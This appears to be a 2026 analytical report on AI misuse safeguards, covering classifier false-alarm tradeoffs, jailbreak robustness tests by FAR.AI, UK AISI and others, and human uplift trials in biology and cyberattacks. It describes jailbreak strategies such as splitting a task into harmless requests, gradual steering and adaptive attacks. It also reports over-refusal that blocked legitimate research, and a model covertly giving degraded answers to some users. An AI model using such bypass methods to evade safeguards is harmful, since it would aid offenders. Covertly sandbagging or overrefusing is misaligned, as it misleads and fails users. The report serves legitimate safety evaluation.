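With the narrow margin, the classifier blocks only one harmless conversation in 2,000, but about six in seven of the conversations it blocks are harmless. Harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to one, so one in 2,000 of them is still five times the number of malicious conversations.

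Going from the narrow margin to the medium one catches 15 more malicious conversations and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra catch. Going from medium to wide blocks more than 11,000 harmless conversations for each extra catch. Blocking that many might be justified if the malicious conversation could contribute to a pandemic, but would clearly be excessive for an attack on a hobbyist's website. This is a reason to set the margin separately for each kind of harm.

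A company that banned everyone who set off an alarm at the medium setting would ban about 50 innocent people for every guilty one. A single alarm therefore justifies only a mild response, such as a second check or a switch to a weaker model. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because an innocent virologist may set one off every working day.

Interconnects quoted early company data showing a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. That figure isn't the false-alarm rate, because it includes correct blocks. It is also an average over very different users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and all of them triggered a fallback, the company could truthfully report a figure below 5% even though people in those fields could hardly use the model for their work.

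### When layers multiply protection

If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, an attack has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of passing all three. If all three fail on the same 10% of attacks, 10% get through and two of the layers add nothing.

Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses can let many more attacks through. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a method that beats every layer, and that the layers are independent for the other 99%. About 1.1% of attacks then succeed, eleven times as many as with full independence, and nearly all of the successful attacks use that method. The share of attacks using it would grow as attackers learned that it worked.

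Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from their human trial. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. (The first figure is probably low because testers had reworded the questions so much that even a model that didn't refuse failed to give the forbidden information.) Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers, so the two classifiers shared only some weaknesses.

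Layers that use different information seem to share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two classifiers that both read a conversation's text helped only modestly. Combining one of them with a probe helped much more, and their errors were less closely related, even though both were trained on the same kind of data.

Adding a stage does not always make a system harder to attack. In the successor system, the larger classifier examines only what the probe flags, so any attack the probe misses gets through, however good the larger classifier is. If the probe missed 10% of attacks and the classifier missed 10% of the rest, 19% would succeed. The second stage reduces false alarms and saves computing. For this arrangement to be safe, the probe has to flag traffic very readily, and it does flag about a hundred times as much as the system finally blocks.

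Splitting a task into harmless requests can defeat input screening, refusal and output screening together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, describes contracted testers who obtained exploits this way in four sessions. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, and the testers needed a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Another filter that checked one request at a time would have helped little. Stored logs could help if the developer can connect the requests and recognise the task they form together.

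### Researchers blocked by mistake

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Such blocks can make the public less safe, because a defender who gets no help may leave a flaw unfixed.

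The biology filters were even broader. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* illustrated the model's strictness with the question "What is protein?" In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic replied that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Its example of useful research that can look dangerous is the work on toxic components of snake venom that led to the blood-pressure drug captopril.

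In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. By the company's later standard, most of the original fallbacks had been unnecessary, though it could not have known exactly which ones before doing this work. Health and classroom questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research. It offers vetted access to some of the people affected.

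For a short time after its release, Fable also gave people who wanted help training leading AI models deliberately worse answers without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A visible block helps attackers learn which wording failed, but honest users can't report a mistake or take the question elsewhere if they don't know that a safeguard has interfered.

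Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky security work as Fable 5's, except that they allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. They also block much less defensive coding than Fable 5's. Retraining a classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, because it can make the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, whereas moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the new model's greater cyber abilities.

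## How robust current safeguards are

In 2026 three groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, the model refused only 59% of requests.

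These results are compatible. The testers used different attacks, had different access to the safeguards and measured different things.

### Four ways to measure robustness

Attack success rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but it depends on which attacks and requests the tester picks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and that GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, refused 91.5% on the same tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Retesting can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but a developer that trains against known attacks can improve its score without making new attacks much harder.

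A tester can instead measure breadth by counting only techniques that work on many different requests. OpenAI worries most about these techniques in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

AISI's researchers often report how many hours their experts needed to break a system. Hours are easy to understand, but they depend on who is attacking. A team that has already broken ten similar systems starts with more ideas than a newcomer. If the team improves as fast as the safeguards, the hours stay the same even though the system has become much harder for everyone else to break.

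FAR.AI measures a model's robustness by the fees an attacker would pay to use the model before finding a universal jailbreak. This makes models easy to compare, but the figures leave out the attacker's labour and the trouble of replacing accounts that the developer suspends.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as a model released six months earlier.

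The times behind that figure come from *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk in which AISI researcher Xander Davies also compared different kinds of request and different companies.

| Comparison | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful content) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
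| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

A public attack that the team already knew worked on the older model in the first row. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from the team having a ready-made attack for only one of the models. Still, Davies considered the change real progress, and said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear of it.

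The second row shows why public claims about jailbreaks are hard to compare. Companies have put special effort into blocking a narrow set of biological requests, so a screenshot of a chatbot being abusive is no evidence that its biology safeguards are weak. A company can also truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while most of its other safeguards fail in minutes.

Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. He also found that more capable models were only slightly more robust. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on difficult science questions accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. He attributed most of the improvement in robustness to companies' work specifically on safeguards, such as adding classifiers.

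Later models fit this pattern. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's red-teamer found in Grok 4.3, but Timm and colleagues found about as many or more in the other four areas they tested. In OpenAI's test of trained refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless ones, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5.

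AISI's 2026 tests concentrated on OpenAI's cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration error.

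Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI fixed them. Some of these jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's cyber protection appears weaker than its biology protection. OpenAI reports that, on sets of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

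AISI has also automated some of this work, and in February 2026 it introduced an attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, taken mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something meant to make the model more cooperative, 17 change the form of the text, and six are follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues report that the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

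Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand without tailoring them to any particular model. The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each area. Half asked for technical content with little legitimate use, and the other half were openly malicious.

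Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each one on eight requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. It repeated the check on 24 new requests, then ran the combinations that passed both checks on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%). The first check would rarely drop a good combination, since one that works 75% of the time passes it about 97% of the time.

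| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

An experienced red-teamer's attacks were far more likely than random ones to be universal in at least one area. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal in this sense, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak areas more efficiently, since random and expert attacks did best in nearly the same areas. So xAI and Google could probably have found these weaknesses themselves with a cheap automated search.

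FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure by dividing its spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, and near-copies of the same jailbreak add little. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who screens techniques cheaply and stops at the first confirmed success. For this attacker, the cost per area ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay about $6,200 rather than $581 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption FAR.AI tried, so it is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

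FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, obscures this by saying that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every area. The biology exception matters because the single-offender argument is most plausible for pathogens.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it proposes for leading models, uses the same techniques. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with weapons or cyberattacks in response to any such technique that is known or easy to discover. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

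### How a lower bound follows from finding nothing

FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't calculate an average cost per jailbreak. It used the statistical rule of three to calculate a lower bound instead.

Suppose that a share q of all the possible combinations is universal. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

(1 − q)^1000

If q were 0.3%, FAR.AI would have had about a 5% chance of finding nothing, and a larger q would make that chance even smaller. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who drew combinations from the same pool would need more than 333 tries on average to find a universal one. If each try cost $42, a figure invented for this example, those 333 tries would cost about $14,000. FAR.AI's full calculation also accounts for screening and for the number of requests needed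 to confirm a success.

The bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tried 10,000 random combinations and still found nothing, the bound in this example would be $140,000, even though the safeguards were the same. So Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be far harder to break than the figure suggests. For the same reason, the "hundredfold gap" between the strongest and weakest models is a minimum.

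The rule of three also helps check smaller tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, NBC News made 20 attempts to jailbreak GPT-5 in 2025, and all of them failed. An attack that worked 14% of the time would still fail on all 20 attempts in about 5% of such tests.

### Why FAR.AI and AISI disagreed

FAR.AI's lower bound applies only to attackers who use its pool of fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI left adaptive methods out of the first version of its test because an iterative search against each model would have cost too much across so many attacks and requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

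AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI helped them by sharing the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An ordinary attacker has to guess which safeguard cut off a reply and why, so an outsider would probably need more hours than AISI did.

The difference between FAR.AI's and AISI's methods explains their results better than anything peculiar to one model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had developed one in six hours. Timing may also have contributed for GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had addressed the jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch on 9 July.

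A third point of comparison is OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour, the search would have cost 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none.

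The 10% figure shows how much the outer layers reduced the attack's effect, since without them it would have left the model's abilities nearly intact. The final zero is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards with this attack in mind. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for over a month with a similar level of inside access, and OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found.

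Fixed attacks are still worth running. They are cheap, the same ones can be used on every model, and a model that fails them will probably also fail against an attacker who adapts. A model that passes has met a minimum standard. Measuring how far it exceeds that standard takes skilled people, who can test only a few systems in the time FAR.AI's software needs to test many.

### How automated judges change the scores

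A test like FAR.AI's produces several hundred thousand replies, too many for people to read, so testers use software to decide which ones are jailbroken. FAR.AI had a small OpenAI model score each reply on how fully it complied, whether it stuck to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as jailbroken only if it passed on all three. People then labelled 600 replies to check the software. Timm and colleagues found that the software had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

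Missed jailbreaks can greatly lower a reported success rate. Among the sampled replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the software marked 206 as safe, but people judged 58 of these to be jailbroken. If the software reported a success rate of 10% and the same proportions held, the true rate would be about 35%.

Missed successes can also push a technique below the 75% threshold. If the software missed 23.6% of successes for every technique, one that really worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal.

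The problem is worst in biology, where the software missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. At that rate, a technique that always worked would score only 67%. But FAR.AI counted ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, so the software must miss fewer answers when a technique is very effective, perhaps because those answers are more complete. Still, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety for biology than for cyberattacks, where the software missed only 11%.

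Wrongly flagged replies distort results more in tests that give an attacker many tries and record whether any of them succeeds. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but a judge independently flags 2.3% of its replies by mistake, there is about a 90% chance that the judge will report at least one jailbreak in 100 tries. OpenAI describes a related problem in its tests of GPT-5.6, where a good score over a large number of attempts requires both the model and the grading software to withstand every attack. OpenAI therefore treats the results as a rough guide.

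Human judges aren't perfectly consistent either. FAR.AI staff re-examined the 84 replies on which the software and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels. Five of the reversals were on replies from GPT-5.5, which reduced its failures in a random sample of 100 from five to zero.

Scores from different studies are even harder to compare because each study defines success differently. In 2023, Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, while Anthropic's bounty trial required at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. FAR.AI required specific, usable guidance but did not check whether it was correct.

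### Tests of consumer chatbots

Most of these testers connected directly to the models, and many had specialist tools. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to what an offender would do. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, GAO investigators covertly tested the four chatbot platforms most used in April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

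Every chatbot refused at first, but the investigators then used known kinds of jailbreak and got a plan from each in under 12 hours. The GAO didn't reveal which company's chatbot had produced which plan, so readers can't use the result to rank the chatbots. The result also doesn't contradict FAR.AI's clean results for the strongest models. The chatbots ran older models, and the investigators needed one plan from each rather than a technique that worked on three-quarters of a long list, though one plan may be all that matters for a single offender.

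Researchers at the technology company Cisco got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages by gradually steering the conversation, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The chatbots gave potentially dangerous answers about biology, which makes it harder to rely on the strong biology results from FAR.AI and AISI. Getting one worrying answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, but Cisco's head of AI threat research says in the same article that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

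In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in the company's tests. The article does not quantify the decline, so it gives no basis for estimating how long a persistent offender would need to get past the safeguards.

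Gray Swan's prompt injection tests show how the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 17% chance of success against Nemotron and less than a 0.2% chance against Gemini. A few months earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's jailbreak test. Google's strong result here may reflect a better model, but it may also mean that Google has worked harder on injections than on jailbreaks. A model's score on one type of attack is not a substitute for testing it on the other.

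When NBC News tested a jailbreak in 2025, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful requests, according to TechRepublic. The jailbreak worked 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT sometimes switched to when a user reached a usage limit. A user who couldn't jailbreak the main model could therefore end up with a more vulnerable one within ChatGPT.

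### Who can get past which safeguards

The 2026 results support a version of the bypass premise in which whether a model can be broken depends on the attacker's skill and resources. The premise is often stated without that condition, as though a model were either breakable or not.

| Attacker | What they got past | Time or money |
|---|---|---|
| GAO investigators with known techniques | Four consumer chatbots, for one attack plan each | Under 12 hours each |
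| User of FAR.AI's toolkit | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology | $102 to $581 per area |
| AISI experts with inside access | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for cyberattacks | Six hours for GPT-5.5, often hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's automated search | GPT-5.6 Sol before the last fixes, on 10% of cyber tasks | Part of a search of over 700,000 chip-hours |

There is good evidence that experts can jailbreak deployed AI systems. AISI has broken every system it has tested, and Davies thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, who keep inventing more sophisticated methods as safeguards improve. An offender with no special skill can jailbreak open-weight models and some leading closed ones. It is much less certain that such an offender could get sustained help with a pathogen from a well-protected closed model. AISI's specialists needed five hours to get such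 help in one case, and FAR.AI's fixed attacks never succeeded.

These results don't show what share of malicious users would get past the safeguards. The 5% in the example of a hundred offenders was invented. Testers recruit skilled people, and some are given information that no offender has, but offenders can copy what skilled people publish. FAR.AI says anyone could find the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of searching.

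How long a jailbreak lasts matters as much as how hard it is to find. OpenAI's private testers started work on 3 June, and the company had fixed everything they reported by the launch on 9 July, so no fix took more than about five weeks. Anthropic needed nearly three weeks in June to restore Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique. In both cases the people who found the jailbreak told the developer. A jailbreak found by an offender, who wouldn't report it, could keep working until monitoring caught it or someone else reported it.

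A patch may block a specific prompt without blocking the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted most of the public techniques in their collection instead of copying them. The adapted versions often still worked.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly therefore affects some offenders much more than others. OpenAI expects someone making a biological weapon to need repeated help as problems come up. Suppose the work takes 12 weeks and each jailbreak lasts two weeks. The offender then needs six jailbreaks in a row, and each search for a new one risks getting the account banned. Someone who can rewrite a prompt might manage that with several days' work, but someone who copied the first jailbreak from a forum would have to wait for another to appear.

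## How much a jailbroken model helps an offender

An offender could keep finding new jailbreaks for twelve weeks and still gain nothing if the model's answers were wrong or the offender could have found them with a search engine. In biology, researchers have tested the uplift premise by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. For cyberattacks, most of the evidence comes from models working alone.

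### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk that a technology adds to what people can already do without it. The paper compares open-weight models with closed models and with older tools such as web search. For a jailbreak, the comparison is with everything the offender could use without one, including open-weight models and the same model's ordinary answers.

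They break the assessment into six steps. The assessor identifies the threat and who poses it, establishes how common the crime already is, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the model adds, estimates how easily society could adapt, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. For example, one had shown that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the public internet.

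They judged that models added a lot of risk for fake sexual images of real people, because non-experts could now make pictures that had previously taken skill, but added little for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They warned that their judgement about vulnerability searches assumed the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

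The earlier example of a hundred malicious users left out marginal risk. It gave the five who got past the safeguards a 1% chance each of completing an attack and treated the other 95 as harmless. Suppose instead that each of the hundred has a 0.1% chance with the internet alone. Without the model, they would carry out 0.1 expected attacks a year. The five jailbreaks add 5 × (1% − 0.1%), or 0.045. Perfect safeguards would then remove about a third of the total risk. If a jailbreak raised each person's chance only from 0.1% to 0.14%, perfect safeguards would remove about 2%.

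How much a model appears to help also depends on the date of the baseline. Anthropic compared its 2025 models with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past measures everything AI has added since then, while a current baseline measures only what one model adds beyond its competitors. A legislator deciding whether AI needs special rules should want the fixed baseline, while the current one is more useful to a company deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak.

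### Plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which 15 small teams played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and planned a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet. The other eleven also had one of two language models from summer 2023 and a short guide to using them that covered jailbreaking. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

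Eight experts scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. An attack needs both, so the overall score was the geometric mean of the two. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations got a 3 instead of a 5. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with a model and those made without one, and the models' most worrying answers generally matched what was already online.

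The control group had only four teams, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams' members probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. The exercise could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A similar exercise gave a different result in 2025. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days writing a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, and those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%.

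Opus 4 had therefore multiplied the average score by about 2.5. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a factor of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a factor of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to be reassuring. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background develop such weapons, and it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The precaution was sensible, partly because the ratio was a poor measure. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a factor of only 4, below the threshold of 5.

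Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. Graders can award 63% to a plan that would never work because they mark each part separately, whereas a real attempt fails if any essential part fails.

Of the seven companies in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind. Recruiting enough people to detect a modest effect takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compared a pre-release model against internet access, started with more than 7,000 invitations and ended with 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

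### Work in the laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only instruction was in safety, plus a short course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

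Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate, so the result is no evidence that the models hindered people, and only weak evidence that they didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

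In the partial results, AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. Their clearest lead was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. In the same analysis, they estimated a multiplier of only about 1.3 for the three core tasks together, although gains on each task might be expected to compound over a sequence.

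The benefit is much larger when all the work is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to just over 17%. That is an increase of roughly three and a half times, though the paper describes novices as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds. On a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Virologists average 22% on questions in their own specialities, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

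### Why good answers don't make a virologist

A novice with a model can therefore outscore virologists on a written test and still fail at the laboratory work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words, such as what healthy cells look like or how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements.

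The trial only partly supports this explanation. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Far fewer completed the DNA assembly task, which depends more on analysis at a computer. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

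Some participants also used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though several tasks depended on judging things by eye. But the people who used AI most did no better at cell culture than the others, so more use alone doesn't seem to improve performance.

Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. A better model can stop making mistakes about DNA sequences, but a novice using it will still lack hands-on practice. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected that people overstated it as a barrier.

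The age of the tested models makes it harder to apply any of these results to late 2026.

| Trial | Newest models tested | Age at publication | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, attack plans | Two models from summer 2023 | About six months | Over three years |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 | New | About a year and a half |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, added in the last weeks | Six months | About sixteen months |

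Laboratory trials are slow to run and publish, so they will probably always describe models that the leading companies have already replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. An offender would also have to obtain a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which their trial provided, and combine the separate tasks into one project, which the trial did not require.

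### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and a model with the right tools can carry out many of the steps itself. The best recent evidence is a test described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cybersecurity, helped review the network's defences. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one contained no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network but gave them no advice on how to do it.

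Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

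Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they did not have to break in from outside, although they had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the computers lacked recent security updates.

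Other differences between the simulated company and real ones could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. The simulated company used no cloud services, which most real companies rely on for part of their security. But it also had no neglected old machines and no employees for an attacker to trick. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could each improve these results.

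Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

The improvement was fast. AISI had reported the first completion of its older, weakly defended network only in April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Tests on real products also show improvement, but with clearer limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

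OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second condition, but its start is easy and it has no defenders.

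AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test has no equivalent of the internet-only groups in the biology trials. The missing comparison hardly matters for a novice, who would have almost no chance of taking over such a network alone, so nearly everything the model achieved would count as uplift. A professional attacker might succeed without the model, which would mostly save them time.

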